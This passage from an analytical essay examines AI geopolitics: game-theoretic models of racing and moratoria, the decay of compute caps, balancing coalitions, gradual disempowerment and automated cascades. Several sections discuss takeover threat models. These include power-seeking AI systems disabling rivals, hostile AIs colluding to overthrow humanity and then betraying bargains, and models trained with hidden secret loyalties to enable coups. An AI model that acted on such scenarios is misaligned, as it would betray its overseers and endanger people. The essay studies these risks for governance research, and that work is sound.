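For two equally capable states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, both states race. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause without a treaty. In between, each state wants to match the other's choice. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Trust, and it is where inspection could change the outcome. Their payoffs imply that with C at 2, a state must be about 79 per cent sure that its rival has paused before it will pause too. With C at 4, it must be only about 31 per cent sure.

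When the states are unequal, the one behind is harder to persuade to pause. If the leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning, it will join a mutual pause once C reaches 0.4, but the laggard will not join until C reaches 2.8. The laggard's racing adds to the danger only if the laggard wins, which is unlikely, so it has the same temptation to race but adds less risk by doing so. This is a good reason to combine a moratorium with shared benefits. If sharing lowers W from 1 to 0.7, the value of C at which two equal states will pause together falls from 1.6 to about 0.8.

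The model disproves the claim that racing is always rational, but we can't tell from it which of its cases matches the real world. Its 15 per cent risk is loosely based on surveys of researchers, and its states choose only once. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would leave less room for a moratorium, which would be bad for a balance among many powers. They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. It includes President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

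A state that has joined must also want to stay. Aarne and Petrie give the agreed balance a value of 1 and victory a value of V. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and the first state to cheat would win a safe race with probability w, cheating does not pay so long as

$$V(1-d)\,w < 1$$

With V at 1.5 and d at 10 per cent, a state will stay in the balance unless cheating first would give it more than about a 74 per cent chance of winning. Good inspection lowers a cheater's chance of winning toward 50 per cent, because its rivals notice sooner and respond. But the result depends heavily on V. If a state thought victory three times as good as the balance, it would cheat even if its rivals noticed at once. Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 reasonable, but they acknowledge that V would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued extra territory and resources in direct proportion to their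 amount. Inspection would hold such a state only if combined with a better bargain or a greater fear of catastrophe.

### Why a fixed limit decays

A cap on compute limits capability only for a while, because developers keep learning to do more with less. If algorithms and training data become g times as efficient each year, then after t years the cap needed to hold capability still is

$$\text{new cap} = \frac{\text{original cap}}{g^{\,t}}$$

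At a rate of threefold a year, the cap has to fall 27-fold in three years. The table applies this rate to the limit of 10²⁴ operations. The largest group of chips the draft treaty would leave unmonitored is 16 H100s, and the last column shows how long they would need to reach the new cap if each did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. They would need about two years to reach the original cap.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Fall needed in three years | Cap after three years | Time for 16 chips to reach it |
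|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 6.3 times | 256-fold | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 3 days |
| 10 times | 1,000-fold | 10²¹ | 17 hours |
| 60 times | 216,000-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 5 minutes |

So a small cluster could, within a few years, reach a limit that was once far beyond it. In the faster cases, inspectors would also have to find much smaller groups of chips. A body with a monopoly on advanced training would have to control more and more of the world's computing, even if its members never meant to give it that much power.

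Nobody knows the true rate. The estimate of a threefold improvement a year comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which derives it from the falling cost of running open models, so it measures training only indirectly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses an older estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given quality halves every 8.4 months, which is about a 2.7-fold improvement a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year.

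Other estimates are higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, or about a 6.3-fold gain a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much larger figure by tracking the cheapest model to reach each level of ability. Anson Ho gives the newest broad estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Ho's best guess is a 10-fold gain a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Across that range, a cap would have to fall by a factor of 8 to 125,000 over three years.

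The cap might slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the largest efficiency gains appear mainly in large training runs, so keeping runs from growing might prevent some of those gains. For small runs of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of progress may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for language models in general. But the paper's experiments were tiny, and Ho thinks that much recent progress has come from better data, which a cap on compute would not stop. Barnett expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need limits on research as well.

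Aarne and Petrie are less worried, because better algorithms usually also help those with the most compute. The leading powers would stay ahead of small groups and could use their stronger models for defence. An agreement would then have to govern only the most advanced AI at any given time. This is a good answer if the aim is to preserve a balance among the leading powers, but it does not help a moratorium, which fails if anyone can train a dangerous model.

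The procedure for changing the cap could matter as much as its starting level. If lowering it takes unanimous agreement, the limit gets weaker every year that the members argue, and a power that wants to race only has to delay agreement. A better treaty would lower the cap automatically on a schedule and require agreement to stop it from falling. Either approach carries risk, since a schedule that assumes tenfold progress each year would be far too strict if the true rate were threefold.

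### Talks without inspectors

Nothing like these regimes existed in December 2026. After a summit that September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could help even governments that barely trust each other, because it lets one explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack.

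Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Unwritten understandings are easy to reach, but inspectors have nothing to check, and each government can later remember them differently.

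Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He is seeking a deal in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The deal, known as the Manchester Compact, would cover people's ability to step in, reports of incidents, and safety checks by independent bodies (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

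Reports and independent checks could be the start of an inspectorate, but the proposal includes no cap on compute or count of chips, so it would not by itself stop a bid for dominance. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead this effort but needs the United States and China on board. Those two could also start without Britain. Barnett suggests that they tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. They could exchange lists of data centres first, since each government can check much of the other's list by satellite.

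## The view that many AI powers would check one another

A balance could also last without inspectors or treaties if the other powers joined forces whenever one grew too strong. They would only have to notice the danger and be strong enough together to stop it, without anyone having to trust the leader's promises or agree on a cap.

### Two against one

Suppose three powers hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the strength that matters in a conflict. Any two outweigh the third, so the leader can't safely attack one rival if the other would help defend it. The leader could gain almost ten more points and still face a stronger coalition, but once it passes 50 per cent, it is stronger than the other two combined.

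The weakest power also has a reason to preserve the leader. If the leader disappeared, the second power would hold 35 of the remaining 60 points, or 58 per cent, and could dominate the weakest. The weakest power therefore gains from restraining the leader but would lose from destroying it. The best argument that a balance can maintain itself is that self-interest leads each power to protect the others in this way.

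Mistrust between the weaker two lowers the threshold. If each holds back a share m of its strength to guard against the other, the leader outweighs what they send against it once its own share exceeds

$$100 \times \frac{1-m}{2-m}$$

If they hold back a fifth, the threshold falls from 50 to about 44. If they hold back a third, it falls to 40, which the leader already has.

*Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks* (Zhang, Li and Mei, 2025) proves a similar result for any number of countries. In its game, each country divides its power among protecting itself, helping friends and opposing enemies. When all the countries are enemies and one is stronger than the rest combined, only that country is safe. If no country is that strong, there is always an equilibrium in which none is safe. For example, with strengths of 40, 35 and 25, the strongest country can direct 25 at the second and 15 at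 the third, which direct the same amounts back and 10 at each other. Each pair of countries then threatens each other equally, so no country is safe but none falls.

The same strengths also allow a much worse equilibrium. If the two weaker powers use all their strength against each other while the leader attacks the second strongest, only the leader survives, and neither of the others could have saved itself by changing only its own strategy. *The Power Allocation Game on A Network* (2018) describes such outcomes with the proverb "when shepherds quarrel, the wolf has a winning game".

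Friendship would rule this out. Li, Morse and colleagues (2017) show in *Countries' Survival in Networked International Environments* that a group of mutual friends survives in every equilibrium if it is at least as strong as all its enemies together. If the powers with 35 and 25 were friends, they would be secure until the leader passed 50, but if they were enemies, their survival would depend on which equilibrium they reached.

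### What a coalition needs from the technology

In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a small lead can grow because land supports cities, cities support research and armies, and armies win more land. A player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually stays ahead, but human opponents foresee this and ally against the leader. AI powers could do the same, perhaps sooner if AI advisers warned them. The comparison makes such alliances look a little too easy, since players can talk instantly and care mostly about winning, whereas a government may depend on trade with the power it ought to oppose.

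The coalition also needs time to act, and how much it has depends partly on how quickly AI systems can improve themselves. If training each new generation takes three months, a leader six months ahead completes only two generations before its rival reaches the same starting point. Better algorithms might shorten training, but chips, power stations and data centres still take months or years to build. A lead of that size could either grow or fade.

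A leader might not need to outgrow its rivals if it could break into their computers. It could delete their models, or insert small faults that spoil training without anyone noticing. A balance is therefore more likely to last if defenders have the advantage in cyberwarfare when AI systems begin to improve themselves.

Information operations could damage the coalition. The leader might publish fake research to mislead rival laboratories, or forge messages to convince one ally that the other is about to defect. In the example above, persuading the two weaker powers to hold back a fifth of their strength would help the leader as much as adding more than five points to its own strength. Little is known about how well AI systems could defend against such deception.

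Defences strong enough to stop a dangerous AI from eliminating its rivals would also stop a well-behaved AI from eliminating a dangerous rival.

### When an attack outruns a defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce the contest to three lengths of time in a draft paper called *The Polarity Problem*. Their powers are AI systems that seek power and can plan. One system appears first and prepares an attack that would permanently disable any undefended rival. A second appears later and prepares a defence. The attack succeeds if

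$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag} + \text{defence time}$$

Suppose the attack takes 30 days, the second system appears 15 days after the first, and its defence takes three days. The defence is ready on day 18, before the attack is complete, and both systems survive. If the attack takes six days and the second system appears 60 days after the first, the attack is complete before the second system can begin its defence.

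Nobody knows the real values, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect both the lag and the defence time to exceed the attack time, at least in a cyberattack. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so the defender has to find nearly all of them. The attacker's advantage may shrink or reverse when both sides invest heavily, because the defender eventually runs out of flaws to fix. In one of their illustrations, the chance that a single system prevails is at least 92 per cent. Their simplest model therefore gives little reason to expect several powers, although they would prefer that outcome.

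Many AI powers are more likely to check one another when the leader has to decide whether an attack is worth the risk. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, peaceful coexistence at 60 and a failed attack at zero. It will attack only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If it has an 80 per cent chance against each rival and the results are independent, its chance of beating them all is 80 per cent with one rival, 64 per cent with two and 51 per cent with three. A third rival would therefore deter an attack that two would not, even without an alliance. But this depends on the rivals being different from one another. If they all run the same software, one flaw could defeat them all, and adding more would not deter the leader.

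Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also find that a system unsure whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself than to attack. They would like to increase this uncertainty, whereas supporters of inspection want rivals to know more about one another. The disagreement comes from the model's assumption that AI systems can't make and keep bargains. Under that assumption, uncertainty makes an attacker hesitate, but when rivals can bargain, it can lead to war, as in Powell's model. Governments do bargain, so inspection seems better for them.

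### Making defence cheap

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up the development of technologies that help defenders more than attackers and don't give more power to a central authority. He calls this d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that decentralised societies do best when defence is easy, and that when it is hard they tend to go through a war of all against all and end up ruled by the strongest.

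For the coalition example, the table gives the share of total strength that the leader must exceed to defeat the other two together. The columns differ in how much stronger than the defenders an attacker must be to win.

| Strength the weaker two hold back | Attacker needs equal strength | Attacker needs 1.5 times as much | Attacker needs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | 67% |
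| A fifth | 44% | 55% | 62% |
| A third | 40% | 50% | 57% |
| Half | 33% | 43% | 50% |

If defending is easier than attacking, that advantage can make up for a lack of trust between defenders. When an attacker needs twice the defenders' strength, two powers that each hold back half of their strength are as safe as perfect allies would be without the advantage. A leader with 40 per cent of total strength could then gain nearly ten percentage points before the balance tipped. If an attacker needs more than 1.6 times the defender's strength, even the weakest power can hold off the leader on its own.

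Buterin's most detailed example concerns engineered diseases. Cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, rapid warning of infection threefold and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. If the effects multiply, transmission falls 18-fold, and a disease that would have spread from each patient to 15 others spreads to fewer than one. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin applies this reasoning to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others that includes an ending in which AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario becomes enormously capable while everyone else's defences barely improve. If the strongest AI can cover the land with factories, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with filters and sensors. Even imperfect defences could deter a power that already has a lot to lose,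 if they made an attack very likely to partly fail.

Software may offer the best opportunity. An AI that finds flaws helps attackers if only they have it, but if everyone has it, developers can fix the flaws before releasing a program. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds such work, points to seL4, the core of an operating system. It gives each component access only to what it needs, and a mathematical proof shows that it keeps the components apart, so an intruder who breaks into one can't easily reach the others. In a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, seL4 helped autonomous vehicles withstand attacks.

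Foresight also wants AI assistants that can find mutually beneficial deals and make promises easier to check. Two programs that can read each other's code might each verify in advance how the other will respond. Allies with such tools could keep less strength in reserve against each other, although a government would still have to show that the program it revealed was the one it used. Foresight's grants for secure AI and neurotechnology total $3 million to $5 million a year, a tiny fraction of private investment in AI.

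Some defences would make a balance less stable. An air filter protects its owner without threatening anyone, but a missile shield can make a first strike more tempting. Defences also have to spread, because if only the leader has them, its rivals become less able to punish an attack and the threshold for attacking falls.

### Whether the defenders would be ready

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that preparation could defeat any particular attack but doubts that anyone would prepare in time. A six-month lead would probably be too large, because the stronger AI could devise an attack its rivals had not thought of, or sabotage their defences. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. Even then, the extra work of making an AI safe might delay a careful company by more than three months.

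Tom Davidson, replying to Kokotajlo, thinks a six-month delay would be tolerable because taking over and building physical infrastructure would both take years. Whether he is right probably depends on the form of attack, since six months matters much less if the leader needs to build an army of robots than if it can disable its rivals through their own networks in an afternoon.

In another reply, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that defences often fail to appear even when they are possible. He asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AI systems had encouraged. This is a good objection to any hope that defence will keep pace by itself, but a weaker one to d/acc, which calls for deliberate effort because the market may not provide enough defence.

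Buterin, a leading advocate of decentralised defence, concedes that d/acc may need more time than the world has. If superintelligence could arrive within about five years, he would support legal liability and, if that were not enough, a central ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips might need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running.

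### Whether several powers would be safer for people

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that several AI powers would probably be safer for humanity than one. Suppose each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If one system takes control of everything, there is a 10 per cent chance that it shares those values. With ten systems, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will share human values, and people may gain further influence by joining coalitions, as small countries sometimes do.

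Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make an exception for persistent conflict. In a long war among AI systems, people might die as bystanders even if many of the combatants wished them well. If such wars were likely enough, taking a one-time risk on a single ruler could be safer. Competition could also gradually erode good values, even in systems that start out friendly.

The 65 per cent figure also assumes that each system turns out friendly or hostile independently of the others. Abram Demski, in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, doubts this because companies train their models with similar methods on similar data. A mistake that makes one system hostile may therefore make them all hostile, which would lower the chance that at least one is friendly back toward 10 per cent.

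Hostile systems might also cooperate. Lukas Finnveden suggested that several could overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Another participant answered that one system might prefer to help people defeat the others in return for perhaps 80 per cent of the universe's resources, instead of sharing them equally with two rivals. But Thane Ruthenis pointed out that people could hardly enforce such a bargain against a superintelligence, so it could betray them after the victory. The safety argument is therefore much stronger when people still control most of the powers, or when the systems differ enough that they don't all fail together.

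### Slow, reluctant and mistaken coalitions

Even a coalition that is strong enough may form too late. Suppose the leading power starts with 40 per cent of the total strength and grows by 30 per cent a year, while the other two grow by 10 per cent. The leader becomes stronger than the other two combined after about 29 months. If they hold back a fifth of their strength, the leader becomes stronger than the force they commit after about 13 months. If AI made all this growth ten times as fast, they would have less than six weeks, instead of 13 months, to agree on what to do.

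Each member would also prefer that the others do the fighting. In the example with three powers, neither of the weaker two can stay out without letting the leader win. But if the leader has 40 per cent and four others have 15 per cent each, any three of the four can outmatch it, so each can hope to save its strength while the other three fight. If each independently joins with a probability of 60 per cent, at least three will join only 48 per cent of the time.

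Some allies may be willing but unable to help. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a country with a power of 6 faces an enemy with 9. It has a friend with 3, exactly enough to make up the difference, but the friend has an enemy of its own with 3 and can spare nothing. Adding up the alliance's strength would overstate the power available against the first enemy.

A coalition can also form against the wrong power. The power with the most data centres may look like the leader while another quietly develops a better AI. If the others focus on containing the apparent leader, they help the real one. Better information about each power's AI would reduce this danger, so inspectors would be useful even in a balance that regulates itself.

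### More poles, more quarrels

Adding poles makes it harder for one to defeat all the rest, but it also creates more pairs that can fall out. The number of pairs among n poles is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Three powers form three pairs, and five form ten. If each pair had an independent 2 per cent chance of war in a given year, the chance of at least one war would be about 6 per cent with three powers and 18 per cent with five. To keep the total at 6 per cent with five powers, the risk for each pair would have to fall to about 0.6 per cent.

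Deutsch and Singer expected war to become rarer as the number of powers grew, and a power with four possible enemies has good reason not to exhaust itself fighting one. If two of five powers did go to war, the other three could still balance one another, which is impossible when the only two powers fight. Extra powers therefore seem to protect more against concentration of power than against disorder.

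Many powers may also form a few camps. Zhang and colleagues simulated countries whose power grew when they were safe and shrank when they were in danger. For the same amount of hostility, average power was higher and inequality lower in worlds closer to structural balance, where friends tend to have the same enemies. Their basic model predicted which countries were safe during the Second World War with over 70 per cent accuracy in each year. That is encouraging, but the model used alliances that historians already know, and a government facing a new AI power would have to guess who would join whom.

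Two firm camps would reduce the mistrust that weakens coalitions. But they would also turn five poles into something close to two, and a quarrel between minor members could draw in everyone else.

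## The view that competition wears the balance down into disorder

Rival powers could stop every bid for dominance and still end up badly. As they compete, they might become steadily more reckless, stop answering to their own citizens, or stumble into war. Threats and alliances aimed at a would-be conqueror do little to prevent these outcomes, because nobody has to intend them.

### Selection against restraint

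A power that spends some of its wealth on anything other than growth will usually grow more slowly than one that doesn't. Bostrom (2004) imagines an extreme case in *The Future of Human Evolution*. In a population of emulated minds, some keep up friendships, hobbies and art. Others work without rest, rent every mental skill from whoever supplies it most cheaply, and spend their earnings on making more copies of themselves. They might lose consciousness if it turned out to be inefficient. These workers can replace the hobbyists without attacking them, because they multiply faster.

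A government could correct this at home by taxing the relentless workers and subsidising everyone else. But it would then grow more slowly than a rival that did neither, and Bostrom writes that selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level".

The same reasoning covers other kinds of restraint among AI powers, such as long safety tests, human control of weapons, or civil rights that slow a government down. Suppose restrained and unrestrained powers each start with half the world's wealth, and restraint lowers the yearly growth rate by c. If growth compounds continuously, the restrained powers' share after t years is

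$$\frac{1}{1+e^{ct}}$$

If restraint lowers growth by one percentage point, this share falls to 27 per cent after a century and 10 per cent after 220 years. If AI makes growth so fast that restraint lowers it by 20 points, the share reaches 10 per cent in 11 years.

Bostrom distinguishes dying out from surviving with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. A nuclear power could survive that way for a long time unless its richer rivals found a way to disarm it. But Bostrom also points out that powers may give up their restraint as soon as they foresee losing ground. In the coming decades, this could matter more than the gradual loss itself. A government frightened by a forecast might drop its safety tests this year, long before a one-point handicap would have ruined it.

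Bostrom argues that if the world is on this course, only a singleton could change it, though he would count a stable alliance of the leading powers as a singleton. He does not claim that the world is on this course.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) tells a similar story about companies. Software learns to manage staff better than managers do, and firms that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated firms come to trade mostly with one another. Some countries loosen their rules to attract these firms, and their economies boom, so stricter countries either follow or lose importance. By the time people are sure the firms' goals are bad for them, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. Production then gradually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

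Critch retells the story with different details, such as engineers losing their jobs before managers or banks automating to keep up with the firms, and the ending stays the same. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. If competition over AI works like that, sabotaging one project or winning a promise from one government would achieve little, because somebody else would take its place. But Critch wrote the endings to match, and real governments might act sooner. Critch also mentions research showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards.

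Whether the powers can agree to stop a race depends on what they want. Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025) separates two problems that people often confuse. In an ordinary arms race, every party would rather put less into weapons, so all would benefit from a deal they could trust. But no deal would work with what Carlsmith calls locusts, beings that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible, because they like the race itself. Today's governments mostly want security and prosperity, which they could have with fewer resources if they didn't race. AI systems or firms that had survived decades of selection for growth might be more like locusts, which is a good reason to make the deal early.

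### People lose influence while the poles stay equal

Governments look after their people partly because they depend on them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that citizens pay taxes, staff the ministries and the police, and can refuse to carry out orders. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and payments for labour about 60 per cent. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from AI profits and guard itself with machines. Elections might continue, but the government would have much less to lose by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which often need their citizens less and answer to them less.

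Competition between countries makes it hard for any of them to avoid handing control to AI. A country that keeps people in charge of its army, economy and regulators might fall behind one that puts AI in charge. If only some countries hold back, the countries with the strongest economies could be those whose people have the least say.

Nobody has to become poorer for this to happen. Suppose human work in a country produces a steady 100 units a year, while AI output starts at 10 units and grows by 30 per cent a year. After ten years human work accounts for 42 per cent of the total, and after twenty for 5 per cent. All the poles could go through this at the same pace. The leader might stay two months ahead throughout, and an intelligence agency that tracked only that lead would call the balance stable.

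The state could share out the proceeds, and people might then live very comfortably. But they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the economic fix makes everything depend on the state behaving well.

The comparison with oil states is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes its people heavily. Strong institutions may therefore outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for a few generations. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. Rival powers could interrupt it in many ways, including sabotage and war, but these would also do harm.

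Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They also quote Critch's later estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. The estimate is one person's judgement, and it covers pollution and armed conflict as well as the loss of political influence.

### A coup in one pole

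In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people lose control without anyone seizing it. But a government that no longer needs many people's cooperation is also easier to seize. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains that someone trying to take power illegally has usually needed willing soldiers and officials, and that AI systems could replace them. A head of state might insist on military AI that obeys one person. The head of an AI company might train models with a secret loyalty, which the models could pass on to the successors they help build. Or a few people might keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan the takeover, break into computers and win over the public.

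A coup like this would be a shock to every pole. Suppose a company's chief executive has hidden such a loyalty in the models that run one country's armed forces, and takes control overnight. Other governments no longer know whether the country's promises hold or who commands its missiles. If their own ministries use the same company's models, they don't know whom those models obey either. They would probably disconnect the models and put their forces on alert, and the new ruler might mistake this for the start of an attack.

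Promises of restraint would weaken most. In the earlier example, the risk that a restrained government would turn aggressive took about four years to exceed what its rival could tolerate, but a coup could raise it that far in a day.

More poles mean more places where a coup could happen. If each pole has an independent 1 per cent chance of a coup every year, the chance of at least one coup within twenty years is 33 per cent with two poles and 63 per cent with five. But with five poles, the usurper would probably hold a smaller share of the world's power.

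Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, training them to refuse to help with a coup, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems instead of one. Each government has good reason to want its rivals to take these steps too, but it could hardly check whether they had, because few states would let foreigners inspect their military AI to find out whom it obeys.

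### The flash crash of 2010

A balance could also break down much faster, through automated systems that react to one another. The best-documented example comes from the stock market, where American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes on 6 May 2010. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at one of the two regulators that investigated, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers.

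At 2.32 p.m. an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth over $4 billion in total. The value of these contracts follows an index of large American companies. The firm used a program that, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price.

This rule created a feedback loop. If 30,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 2,700 in the next. Fast automated traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume. If this doubled the volume to 60,000, the program would sell 5,400, even though no new long-term buyer had appeared.

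FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2.45. In those 13 minutes, investors getting out of the market, including this firm, had sold about 80,000 contracts, while investors getting in had bought only 50,000. Traders who profit from price differences between markets also carried the selling from one market to another.

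At 28 seconds past 2.45, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices steadied and then began to rise. The program kept going until 2.51, so it must have sold more contracts after the pause (about 40,000) than before it. The pause helped before anyone understood the problem. The regulators' staff published their final report on 30 September, almost five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

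The exchange objected that the firm's order was legitimate and made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's trading in E-Mini contracts. If so, a modest shock was enough because the market was already fragile. Without the program, there would on paper have been enough buyers for the other sellers' 45,000 contracts, though traders might have behaved differently.

### Cascades between rival powers

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect similar trouble among AI agents, which already trade valuable assets and recommend actions to military commanders. Systems that adapt to one another can create feedback loops, and errors that are tolerable in one system can compound across a network. This can happen even when each agent does what its owner told it to do, as the selling program did in 2010.

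Suppose one country's automated cyberdefence notices an intrusion and responds by probing a rival's network. The rival's system treats the probe as an attack and responds in turn. If each response provokes R further responses on average, the expected total, counting the first, is

$$1+R+R^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-R}$$

as long as R is below 1. With R at 0.5 the total is two responses, and with R at 0.9 it is ten. Once R reaches 1, the expected total has no limit. Two governments could therefore connect a few more systems, or let them react a little more freely, and notice hardly any difference until a minor incident set off a crisis.

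Critch describes a "flash war" in which two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and have promised to retaliate massively. A malfunction in one system starts the war. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in another people make the final decision but rely on the same false report. So leaving the decision to a person helps only if that person has another way to find out what is happening and enough time to use it.

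Asking several AI systems to confirm a warning may not help much either. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that agents built alike can all fail on the same input, and that their shared mistake looks like agreement. If three independent systems each gave a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, all three would do so together once in a million cases, but if they had the same flaw, they could do so once in a hundred.

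The comparison with the stock market has limits. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that groups of advanced AI agents were still relatively rare, so much of their evidence came from simpler systems and experiments. A capable AI might also have noticed that prices had stopped making sense, which the 2010 program was not built to do. But in 2010 the exchange could limit the damage by pausing everyone at once, and exchanges could later cancel many of the most extreme trades. Rival powers have neither safeguard, because no authority can pause two hostile armies and nobody can cancel a missile strike.

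The powers could agree on pauses in advance. For instance, their cyberdefences might be allowed to block an intruder immediately but have to wait an hour before striking back. Each side would need to trust that the other's systems had the same delay, because waiting would be risky if the rival could strike at once. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in 2026 could help officials use that hour well, but it could not stop a cascade that ended before they made contact.

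### How much restraint costs

Selection is a serious threat only if restraint slows growth a lot. If it lowers growth by a tenth of a percentage point a year, the restrained powers would take about 2,200 years to fall from half the world's wealth to a tenth of it. Some restraint may even bring benefits that make up for the lost growth. A country that tests its AI systems properly will have fewer accidents, and Jackson's argument about resilience implies that this advantage could compound.

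A patient power might also grow as fast as a reckless one by doing the same things for now and using the resources it gains differently later. Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If one power wants to fill the world with happy people and another with paper clips, both first need energy, factories and weapons, and neither has an obvious advantage in getting them.

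Carlsmith doubts the assumption always holds. A power that refuses to lie or exploit people can't copy a rival that does both. A power that has to protect fragile humans has a weakness its rival may lack, and a power that stops to think may lose to one that doesn't. Locusts might gain a little speed by burning resources anyone else would want to keep. A commenter on the talk replied that defence will probably be easier than attack in space, so slower powers could keep most of what they reached first.

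States face a more immediate problem, because a government that puts off its people's welfare for thirty years to keep up with rivals must still want to provide it at the end. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, its citizens may by then be unable to make it do so. Patience is therefore a better strategy for an AI system with fixed goals than for a country whose goals depend on who has influence in it.

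Rules that bind all the powers equally would avoid the problem, because following them would put no power at a disadvantage. The powers could adopt the same tax on AI labour, for example, or the same minimum period for safety tests. Some rules would be much easier to verify than others, since inspectors can count chips but would struggle to measure whether citizens still influence their government. Kulveit and colleagues add that the temptation to get around a rule grows with the value of what it forbids.

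Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, at least to keep locusts out, but he finds the necessary powers frightening. An authority strong enough to stop any group from growing too fast could become a tyranny or stifle discovery and experiment.

### A dispute among researchers

Since July 2025, researchers have held workshops on what kind of stable world could follow AGI, but they are far from agreeing. An organiser wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025) that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests survive, and that the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

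The sharpest disagreement at the first workshop was about whether competition forces states to mistreat their people. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, argued that it sometimes does. In earlier work quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, MacInnes and co-authors wrote that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". On this view, even a harmless-looking invention can reduce welfare if it makes harsher states more competitive. An unconvinced listener, Schaeffer (2025), wondered in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong.

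Patell, the co-author of the work on restraint, gave a direct rebuttal. With only two states, Patell argued, there is an equilibrium in which welfare survives. A repeated game with invented numbers shows one way this could happen. Suppose each government gains 10 a year while both look after their citizens. A government that starts to squeeze its people gains 13 in the first year, but then its rival copies it and both get 8 a year from then on. If a government values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, it does better to keep looking after its people when

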